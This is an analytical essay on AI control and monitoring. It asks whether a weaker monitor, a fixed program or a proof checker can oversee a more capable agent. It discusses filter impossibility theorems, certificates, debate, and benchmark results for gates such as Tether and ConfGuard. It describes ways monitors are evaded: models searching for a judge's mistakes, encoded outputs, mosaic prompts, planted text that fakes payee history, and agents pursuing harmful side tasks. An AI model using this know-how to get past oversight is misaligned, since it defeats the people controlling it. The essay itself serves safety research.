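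A more important reply is that a program can enforce a limit without predicting the next action, as the cash machine does. Arbital itself accepts that we can know something about agents smarter than ourselves, since we can often be more confident about where their actions will lead than about which actions they will take. It also makes an exception for domains simple and closed enough that we already know the best possible play, such as noughts and crosses, where a smarter agent can't surprise us with a better move.

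Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that an agent building a more capable successor has to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact outputs. Its reasoning must therefore rely on claims that hold for every action the successor could take. Ray's proof about gates establishes a claim of this kind, so it doesn't require predicting which actions a clever model would choose.

This reply works for the daily cap, since the model can search through a million transfers without finding one that exceeds the cap and still gets through. But the rule on personal data depends on a fallible judge, and a capable model can search for the judge's mistakes. This is the best argument against weaker monitors, and it applies to every rule that depends on meaning. The damage from such a search depends on both the capability gap and how well the model knows the monitor, because a model that cannot tell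 how the monitor will judge an action has to guess which violation will pass.

### Judging text by what it means

People sometimes argue that monitoring is hopeless by citing proofs that some questions about programs have no general solution. The best known is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

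Suppose someone offers a checker that reads any program and determines, without ever being wrong, whether running it would delete the customer database. If we add a last line that deletes the database to a program that otherwise doesn't touch it, the new program deletes the database if and only if the original one finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

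In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply the theorem to filters on what a language model may read or write. They distinguish semantic censorship, which permits or forbids text by its meaning, from syntactic censorship, which depends only on its form, for example whether it contains words on a list. Language models read and write programs, so a semantic filter may have to judge code by what it does, which no algorithm can do correctly in every case.

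Rice's theorem applies equally to all algorithms. Even a monitor far more capable than the model cannot solve the problem in general, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a matched monitor to a weaker one.

This result doesn't rule out useful monitors of either kind. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory, although they cite decades of work on detecting viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice. A filter can also correctly classify nearly all the programs that people actually write and refuse the ones it can't classify, though it will then block some safe programs. A gate on actions can often avoid the question. It can let the script run, check every access to the database, and refuse the deletion if the script attempts it.

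Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result for texts of limited length. It assumes that a user can instruct the model to put its answer into any reversible code, and that the filter sees only the coded answer. Pairing some permitted texts with an equal number of forbidden ones creates such a code, and a user who knows it can read each permitted text as the forbidden one paired with it. If a forbidden text remains forbidden in code, a filter that doesn't know which codes the user has must either forbid everything or permit everything.

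The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a language model alone may not manage this, but they think one with a code interpreter could. The filter lacks the key, and greater intelligence doesn't supply it. A very capable monitor that receives only the answer may have no way to recover the key, while a simple host program that has logged the whole conversation might have it, because the user had to explain the code to the model.

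Capability doesn't help much against a "mosaic prompt" either. In this attack, a user requests the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. Ransomware, for example, is software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for unlocking them, but its individual functions can all have innocent uses. A monitor that looks at each conversation on its own will correctly judge each request harmless.

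Strict rules about form avoid some of these problems. In the extreme case, the host program lets the model return only answers from a list approved in advance. No unexpected text can then reach the user, but the model can do little more than choose from the list. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that censorship should be treated as a computer security problem, since that field has long used access controls and user monitoring to limit risks it cannot eliminate. Their impossibility results thus lead them towards the methods favoured by people who think a small fixed program is enough.

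### Filters with less time, and with more

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) contains the formal result that comes closest to showing that a monitor must match the model. The paper studies a filter that reads each prompt before an untrusted model receives it. The filter should reject prompts that would lead to harmful outputs and accept nearly all harmless ones. Its builders may query the model as much as they like while training the filter, but once in use, the filter doesn't have full access to the model's internal workings.

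The main result, Theorem 1, is that for some models no filter of this kind can succeed if it runs much faster than the model. An attacker can easily produce prompts that make such a model give harmful outputs, and the filter cannot distinguish these prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that some puzzles can be created quickly but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve.

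The capability gap in this theorem is a gap in computing time. The model has enough time to work out a meaning in the prompt that the filter cannot, which is what people fear when a capable model is paired with a monitor that uses little compute. Ball and colleagues think it realistic to assume that the filter runs faster than the model, partly because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it.

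Theorem 4 shows that a filter on outputs can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, so the computing time that would get around Theorem 1 is not enough here. Such a filter reads both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that for every language model there is a second one, about as fast, whose answers are harmful by some standard, and that no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. "Efficient" excludes only filters whose running time grows out of all proportion to the size of the problem.

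The filter fails because the harm lies in the answer's real-world consequences, which neither the filter nor the model can look up. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending excluding clients with certain characteristics. A reader as clever as the plan's author might miss that recommendation, even with more time to study the plan.

Theorem 4 therefore counts against both weaker monitors and the view that matching the model is enough. So do two further theorems about prompt filters. If the model uses cryptographic keys to cooperate with the attacker, filters that are efficient in the same technical sense fail even if they don't run faster than the model. Ball and colleagues direct their results at a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to build AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals and to use them, among other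 things, as guardrails for AI agents. Bengio's group accepts that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent. Ball and colleagues reply that even a more powerful guardrail may miss some dangerous outputs.

All these theorems prove that certain models exist, but they don't show that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real. In 2016, for instance, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorems, but Ball and colleagues go well beyond them in concluding that intelligence "cannot be separated from judgment". Filters could fail completely against a few peculiar models and still work well against the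 models that companies train.

The theorems also concern only filters that work from outside the model. They leave open whether a monitor that reads the model's internal states, for example through an activation probe, could detect what an outside filter cannot. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the output. A transfer that takes the day's total above £1,000 is easy to recognise, so the gate will refuse it even if the model is one of those in Theorem 1 and the prompt that caused the transfer looked harmless.

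## The case that a weaker monitor can be enough

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 requires a search. Trying the primes in order gives 83 on the 23rd attempt, though a good arithmetician may get there sooner by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7². Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes the same multiplication no matter how someone found the numbers, so a schoolchild can check a world-class mathematician's answer.

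People who think a weaker monitor can be enough want the language model to do most of the work of establishing whether an action is acceptable. The model would have to send a certificate with each answer or action, containing extra information that makes the answer or action easy to check. The host program would refuse anything without a valid certificate. The arguments for a matched monitor mostly assume that the monitor must judge each action without this help.

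### When checking takes less ability

The gap in difficulty between factoring and multiplying grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two well-chosen 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer factor their product in a human lifetime.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question an NP question if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Most of them suspect that some of these questions are much harder to answer than to check, but they haven't proved it, and their estimates of the gap can change. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI claimed in October 2026 to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow any method for a certain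 search problem must be. If the disproof holds up, some searches can be done faster than people thought, but a monitor's job would be no harder, because it depends on checking being fast, whether or not searching is slow.

The asymmetry is less helpful for claims of absence. A single input that makes a script leak customer data proves that it can leak, but the claim that it never leaks covers every possible input, and there may be no short proof of that. A gate usually has to establish a claim of this second kind, that an action does no harm, and a model with harmful aims won't provide evidence against itself.

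### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Some claims are cheap to check even without a certificate. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices, A and B, which are square tables with n rows and n columns, and reports that the product is C. The method taught in school takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check the result:

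1. Pick a random column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final columns differ.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is the column (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the check rejects C. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Overall, the check catches this error for two of the four possible columns.

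A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D be the difference between AB and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check can miss the error only if row i of D times r is zero. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes that total by d, so at most one of the two choices gives zero. If the check is repeated with fresh random columns, a wrong product passes all k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k.

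Each round takes at most 3n² multiplications. For tables with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, and the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. Redoing the product by the school method takes a trillion multiplications.

A learned monitor has particular blind spots that a capable model could search for in private. Freivalds' bound, by contrast, holds for every wrong product because the randomness comes from the host program, so the model cannot find an error that is more likely to pass than the bound allows. With 20 rounds per attempt, submitting a million wrong products would give the model a chance of up to 61% of getting one accepted, but the host program would have logged nearly a million rejections. Using 60 rounds would cut the chance to below one in a trillion. The host program must pick r only after the model has reported C, because a model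 that knew r was (1, 0) could put all its errors in the second column, where the check would miss them.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) is about running a program written by a stranger. He and Peter Lee had tested the idea a year earlier on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Packet filters run fastest inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty or hostile one could do great damage.

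The computer that will run the filter publishes a policy, for example that the filter may read the packet but write only to its own patch of memory. The filter's author sends the code together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer derives a logical formula from the code that, if true, guarantees the code obeys the policy, and then checks line by line that the proof establishes this formula. If it does, the filter can run at full speed without further checks. Changing the code in transit will probably make the proof invalid, but if the proof still passes the check, the altered code also obeys the policy.

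Rice's theorem shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it is safe. Necula's method doesn't need such a checker, because the program's author has to find a proof of safety and the receiver rejects any program without one, even if the program is safe.

The checker has to be correct, so its builders keep it small. In the early 1970s, Robin Milner and colleagues built LCF, a system in which only a small core of code could create theorems, by applying a fixed list of logical rules. Users could add programs of any complexity to search for proofs. A bug in one might stop it from finding a proof, but it couldn't create a false theorem. Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to write proofs a computer can check, has a similar core called the kernel. People can study and test the kernel, much as Anderson wanted for a reference monitor, and it doesn't need to be larger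 when a more capable model writes the proof.

### What a Lean check covers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of proofs and a procedure for revising the papers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the results came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families. Lean's kernel can check a proof that few people could have found, without any information about why the theorem matters.

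But somebody has to produce the certificate. In September, OpenAI announced a model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised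 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about those without a Lean check. To check those, readers still need roughly the ability of a mathematician in the field.

A Lean check also establishes only the formal theorem, not the argument in the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. They also found an estimate that uses four extra derivatives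 in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and five in the closest Lean version. Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

This mismatch is acceptable for monitoring, which requires the theorem to be true but doesn't require the paper. A mismatch between the formal theorem and the claim people care about is more serious. In late October, OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a fierce critic of the announcement, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only "weak existence", which doesn't qualify under the official description of the prize problem unless the proof also establishes further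 properties. If he is right, the kernel correctly accepted a proof of a weaker claim than the one OpenAI advertised. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the committee's assessments of this part as mainly checks that the formal statement agrees with the claim in words. Experts had to make that comparison because a kernel can't.

People can limit this problem by writing the formal statement before the model starts and letting the model supply only the proof. They then need to get the statement right once, rather than every time the model acts.

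### Questioning a far stronger prover

The certificates described so far are texts that a checker reads from beginning to end. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied checkers that can also ask questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and any prover must have only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

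The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a few years later, shows how a weak verifier can manage this. Take the formula x + 2xy + 3y and add up its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the total is 10. Suppose the prover claims 11:

1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The correct formula is 4x + 3, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. To support the claim of 11, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 5x + 3.
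2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The false formula gives 28 and the correct one 23, so the prover now has to defend 28.
3. The verifier asks for the original formula with x set to 5. The correct answer is 13y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 23. The prover has to send another false formula, such as 18y + 5.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 2. The prover's formula gives 41. The verifier puts x = 5 and y = 2 into the original formula, gets 31 and rejects the claim.

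Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false claim goes undetected in a round only if the verifier happens to pick that point. With 50 variables, the sum has more than a quadrillion terms, but the verifier needs only 50 rounds. If each variable appears only to the first power and the verifier picks from a billion values, a false total goes undetected with probability at most 1 in 20 million.

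This helps with claims of absence. "None of these quadrillion inputs makes the program leak" means that the number of leaking inputs is zero, and that number can be written as a sum. Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that interactive proofs can settle. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer using memory that grows as a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. A quick verifier can therefore check answers that it could not compute itself.

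The filters in Ball and colleagues' theorems lack this advantage because they read what they receive and cannot question anyone. But Shamir's result applies only to questions that someone has turned into an exact calculation, and even an honest prover may need far more computing power than any real model has.

### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version for questions of human judgement in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker program picks the winner. Each model gains only when the other loses, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If one model calls an email harmless, its opponent can point to the sentence about the man who runs the bakery on Mill Lane, and the judge can focus on that sentence.

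"AI safety via debate" shows that a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE if two models debate it with perfect play. If a single model presents one fixed argument, the same judge can settle only questions in NP. The paper also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two debaters, one of them honest, chose the pixels.

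Perfect play may again require an impossible amount of computing. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras reduced the computing needed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their scheme, one debater writes out a long calculation, including some steps that call for human judgement. The other debater names a step it considers wrong, and the judge examines that step. The honest debater needs to do only a manageable amount of work beyond the calculation itself, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power.

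It does have to be able to carry out the calculation, though, and the obfuscated-arguments objection applies to this requirement. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the objection in 2020 after trying out debates between people. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible sub-claims, perhaps a thousand. The honest debater is sure that at least one sub-claim is false, because the conclusion is false, but can't find which one. Challenging one at random may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the flaw. The judge can't reject every long argument either, since a sound one would look the same.

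Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover still splits its claim into sub-claims, but the opponent, called the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to locate the flaw. The prover can win only by showing that some of these estimates are wrong. If each of the thousand sub-claims gets 99.9% and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where the flaw is cannot say which estimate to correct.

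The same arithmetic hurts an honest prover whose argument depends on every one of a thousand steps. The guarantee therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities shift slightly. It is an open question whether most important truths have stable arguments.

Debate allows the judge to be weak, but the opponent needs abilities comparable to those of the model it argues against, so a company that uses debate as a monitor still has to run a second capable model. The theorems also assume that the two models compete. If sending a harmful email serves both models' goals, they can agree to call it harmless. Experiments are needed to show how well weak judges do against trained models.

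### Certificates about the outside world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want to extend proofs to what AI systems do outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces or checks a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The certificate might be a full proof or only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

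For a controller that runs a chemical plant, engineers can write down much of this. The specification might be that the pressure stays below a given value, and the world model would consist largely of equations they already use. A capable system could spend weeks looking for a good control plan and a proof that it is safe, and a small checker could then verify the proof.

For open-ended work, however, the proposal, like Simplex, lacks a good model of how people will react, and nobody has written an exact specification of "don't mislead people". Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write world models and specifications. But somebody still has to judge whether those are right, because a valid proof based on a wrong world model can lead the monitor to approve a harmful action. Judging this is the same kind of task as deciding whether a Lean theorem matches the claim in words.

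### A certificate for the personal-data rule

A weaker monitor of this kind therefore works only if someone can state the claim exactly, the certificate is short enough to check, and the model has to supply it. The assistant's rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients tests all three conditions.

Making the model supply a certificate is the easy part, because the host program controls send_email and can refuse to send any message to an unapproved recipient without one. The host can enforce this rule even if the model doesn't cooperate.

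Stating the claim is much harder. "This message contains no personal data" isn't exact, as the sentence about the bakery shows. A programmer can replace it with a claim such as "every sentence in this message appears word for word in the company's public brochures". The model's certificate is then a short list that gives a document and line number for each sentence, and the host program compares each sentence with the text at that location. A message of 12 sentences takes 12 comparisons, and a more capable model has no better chance of getting a false reference accepted.

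However, the substitute does not match the rule exactly. Suppose the company is a pharmacy and the assistant sends a customer's employer two sentences from a public leaflet on living with diabetes. Every reference is correct, but the choice of leaflet may reveal the customer's illness. The substitute also blocks any sentence the assistant writes itself, even a harmless one such as "Thank you for your patience, your parcel left this morning".

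To allow new sentences, the host program needs some other evidence that they are harmless. A second model can search the draft for personal data and quote what it finds, which gives a weak judge something specific to examine. If it finds nothing, that doesn't prove the draft is harmless, because the model may have missed a detail such as the bakery. The host program must then refuse the message or rely on a judge that can be wrong.

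## How much harm can be written as rules about actions

A small fixed program can prevent much of the harm an agent could do only if much of that harm resembles a transfer above the daily cap rather than a misleading email. The most useful evidence comes from agents with a command line.

### Following data through a command

The text of a command often doesn't reveal what the command will do. If it starts a Python script, for example, the script may open any file and contact any server. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, deal with this by running the command first and judging its effects before they become real. Their gate, also called Tether, works like this:

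1. It runs the proposed command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so the real files don't change. A local proxy holds back any request to the network.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data.
3. It translates the system calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
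4. It checks each action against a policy. The policy can refer to labels on files, which range from Public to Secret and also mark whether the contents come from a trusted source.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Suppose a company labels its inventory, servers.csv, as Sensitive. The agent may read this file for local checks and may upload a public status report, report.txt, to GitHub. The agent uploads the report, which Tether allows because the report's label is Public. The agent then copies the inventory into the report. Tether allows the copy because nothing has left the machine, but it changes the report's label to Sensitive. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether refuses it.

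A gate that checked only the text of each command would have to produce the same result both times. Tether needs only one rule because the label follows the data through any number of intermediate copies. A report copied from a public template keeps its Public label and can still be sent. Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file would have blocked that report too. CaMeL also labels data, but it relies on tools whose effects the programmer knows in advance.

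System calls don't show which data a program used. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether assumes that data went from the first to the second. If a command prints a file's contents into the agent's conversation, Tether raises the label on the agent's working memory, which restricts what the agent can write or send afterwards. These assumptions prevent some leaks that Tether would otherwise miss, but they also make it block some harmless actions.

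The policy has 24 rules, along with lists of protected files and permitted servers. Sistla and colleagues used the Lean proof checker to prove that the policy guarantees seven properties for action sequences of any length, including that data labelled Secret never reaches a server outside the local network. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls correctly, so the researchers also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past the gate on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, because each success exposed a gap in the tracing that the researchers could then close.

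### Results on the runs that Tether can trace

The main test replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering on machines that run several services. An agent carried out an ordinary task in the benign runs and also pursued a harmful side task in the harmful ones.

For comparison, the researchers tested the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same runs. In auto mode, a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews proposed commands. They tested it with its default instructions and again with the text of Tether's policy added.

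| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Benign runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% of 199 | 2.3% of 218 |
| | Auto mode | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% of 145 | 5.0% of 1,372 |
| | Auto mode | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| Both | Tether | 100% of 344 | 4.7% of 1,590 |
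| | Auto mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The language model applied the policy inconsistently. It sometimes allowed requests to servers not on the permitted list, and it could give different verdicts on the same run. It also failed to detect harmful behaviour inside scripts, which Tether could trace. But most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only 2 of 145 harmful runs and stopped a third as many benign runs as Tether did.

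Tether stopped 74 benign runs. In 50 of them, the agent tried to edit a protected file, such as the system's list of user accounts, although the task hadn't asked for this. In 7, it contacted a server that the task hadn't mentioned. In the other 17, commands such as a broad search read secret or sensitive files. A broad search opens every file, whether or not the agent uses its contents. Sistla and colleagues consider the 57 refusals over edits and server contacts correct under the policy, though a user whose software installation fails because of one may disagree.

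### What "in scope" leaves out

The perfect score covers only runs that Sistla and colleagues classed as "in scope". They excluded runs that they couldn't replay from start to finish or whose outside services they couldn't imitate. From the rest, they kept only runs in which every action ran in the foreground, and in which Tether could trace each action and had a model of its effects. Harm that depends on the meaning of permitted actions was therefore out of scope. The score shows that Tether reliably stops the violations it can represent, but not how common they are.

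The test also favored the policy because the researchers had tuned its rules on benchmark runs. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tried them on the runs, and they repeated this until the policy had the seven properties without blocking too many benign runs. They report no separate test on unseen runs, so the false-block rate could be higher on new tasks.

The rules were the same for every task, but the researchers set the labels and lists separately for each one, using its description and no information about the harmful side task. For instance, they allowed writing to a protected folder if the task required it. Somebody has to understand the task well enough to make such decisions, so the fixed program still depends on general ability. But the decisions are made before the run starts, when the agent cannot influence them, and the program can then apply them to thousands of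 commands.

The paper's third research question concerns the runs outside the scope, where a monitor would have to understand content to recognise what the agent was doing. These make up 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs. An example is a malicious change to code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues conclude that such attacks "cannot be prevented by any formal guardrail without sacrificing utility".

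Another 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena used background processes or databases. Tether cannot follow data through these, but it can ban them. The paper gives no counts and doesn't make clear whether all these percentages are shares of the same total. If they are, Tether could follow only about 36% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 6% of LinuxArena runs in detail.

A ban on databases would stop much ordinary software work. The researchers report how many runs the bans would intercept, but not how many benign runs they would stop. Better tracing could make the bans unnecessary, because a program can in principle follow data through a database query. But it would not help with the malicious code change, because Tether can already trace that edit.

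So in roughly a quarter of the runs on these two benchmarks, the harm can't be written as a rule about actions. That share may differ in real use. MonitoringBenchHonest has only four harmful side tasks, and a different four could have given a very different share. Benchmark designers also tend to choose harmful goals whose success is easy to check, so semantic harm may be more common outside benchmarks.

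*AgentTrust* (2026) argues that rules must fail when a harmless and a harmful action look identical and differ only in "destination, scope, or content". This overstates the problem for destination and scope, which Tether checks with its lists and labels, but the argument is much stronger for content.

### Rules that use the history of a run

A harmful tool call can also look identical to a harmless one. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier events in the trace can help distinguish them. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules about the order and timing of events. No agent was running, so the results show when a rule would have fired, not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

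The first set had five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings. On AgentDojo runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of 123 benign runs. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark of attacks whose steps look harmless individually.

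On AgentDojo, these rules made no real use of history. The user writes only one message, at the start, so the recorded runs contain no approvals. Every payment broke the payment rule, so a filter that flagged all payments would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

The next rule did use history, and fires only when the payee has never appeared in the account records. The assistant might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The rule allows the payment if it goes to a supplier who appears in those transactions, and flags it if it goes to an account number that appears only in an email.

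This rule flagged fewer benign banking runs than a rule that flags every payment (24.0% compared with 44.0%), but it also detected fewer successful attacks (70.0% compared with 79.2%). There were only 25 benign runs, so the number flagged fell from 11 to 6. In a larger comparison of 700 benign banking runs from many models, the new rule cleared 75 that the broader rule had flagged. A similar rule for email recipients reduced the share of benign runs flagged from 15.2% to 10.9% and the share of attacks detected from 42.5% to 39.2%.

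The payee rule flags only some of the payments that the payment rule flags, so it cannot catch an attack that the payment rule misses. Using history here makes the monitor more precise, but it also makes the monitor miss some attacks. The monitor catches more with history only when compared with a per-call rule lenient enough to let ordinary payments through. Even with history, it will flag a genuine first payment to a new supplier.

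The history also has to be trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues found that text planted in the material the agent reads could make an attacker's account look like an established payee, which reversed the verdict in 94% of the 403 banking runs the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to accept a payee as known only if the record came from a lookup the agent itself had made. This stopped all the tested attacks without changing the rule's detection or false alarms. The two versions gave identical results on runs without planted text, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the weakness.

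Approval rules might work better where users can reply. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a collection of customer service tasks, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

The general rules performed poorly on a third collection, R-Judge, firing on 23.6% of 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of 270 safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as misinformation, unsafe advice or leaked private information. About 29% of STAC cases also involve such content. The share of harm that rules can cover therefore depends heavily on which harms a benchmark includes.

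### One fact about worn engines

A rule can use knowledge about the world if someone can write that knowledge down. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent that schedules engine maintenance. A trained model uses sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles an engine has left, and a language model decides what to do. An attacker who tampers with the readings might cause a needless overhaul or hide the fact that an engine is about to fail.

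Checking the source of the estimate doesn't help, because it came from the correct source. In one test, tampering succeeded in 54% of cases with or without a gate that makes this check, and in 12% with ConfGuard.

ConfGuard checks estimates of an engine's remaining life. A worn engine doesn't recover, so its remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. If an engine was estimated to have 70 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have about 60 now, and an estimate of 3 or 110 is implausible. ConfGuard adjusts the last 30 accepted estimates for the time that has passed, takes their median, and refers the new estimate to a person if it differs from that median by more than a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using records of normal engines, so that on average no more than 5% of a normal engine's readings should go to a person.

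A second check covers the agent's decision. A fixed rule converts the estimate and its margin of error into one of three instructions: maintain now, inspect, or do nothing. ConfGuard rejects the agent's work order if its urgency doesn't match that instruction. The five open language models in the study were given the rule, but they broke it in 41% to 65% of ordinary cases on the first attempt. Larger models would probably do better than these fairly small ones, but a few lines of code apply the rule correctly every time.

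Arunkumar and colleagues tested the first check on 10,196 sets of readings from 100 simulated engines. They assumed an attacker who knows how the monitor works and has one chance to change an estimate without detection. Against a monitor that used only the possible range of remaining life, this attacker could cause a false alarm for 52.9% of readings from healthy engines and hide the danger for 15.1% of readings from failing engines. ConfGuard reduced these shares to 4.6% and zero, and it referred 2.7% of normal readings to a person. A statistical anomaly detector stopped a fixed attack completely, but an attacker who knew its threshold could cause false alarms for 50.4% of readings.

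ConfGuard is far less capable than the language model it monitors. It can't read a repair manual or choose a spare part, but it can use one fact about engines to reject many false estimates. Orders for the wrong part or technician still went through almost as often as without ConfGuard. An attacker who shifted the estimates gradually could also shift the history that ConfGuard compares them with, which caused false alarms for 63.8% of readings from healthy engines. The approach also needs a quantity with a known physical limit.

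### When a language model writes the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow. According to Sistla and colleagues, security specialists needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux. Language models have made writing rules much cheaper, which weakens the objection that hand-written monitors cannot keep up with general tools. In *ActPlane* (2026), a model translated 607 written policies, 28% of which depended on the order of events, into rules that an operating system can enforce. Each translation cost less than three cents. Claude Opus 5 wrote checks for all 823 mandatory rules in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow the rules of software projects.

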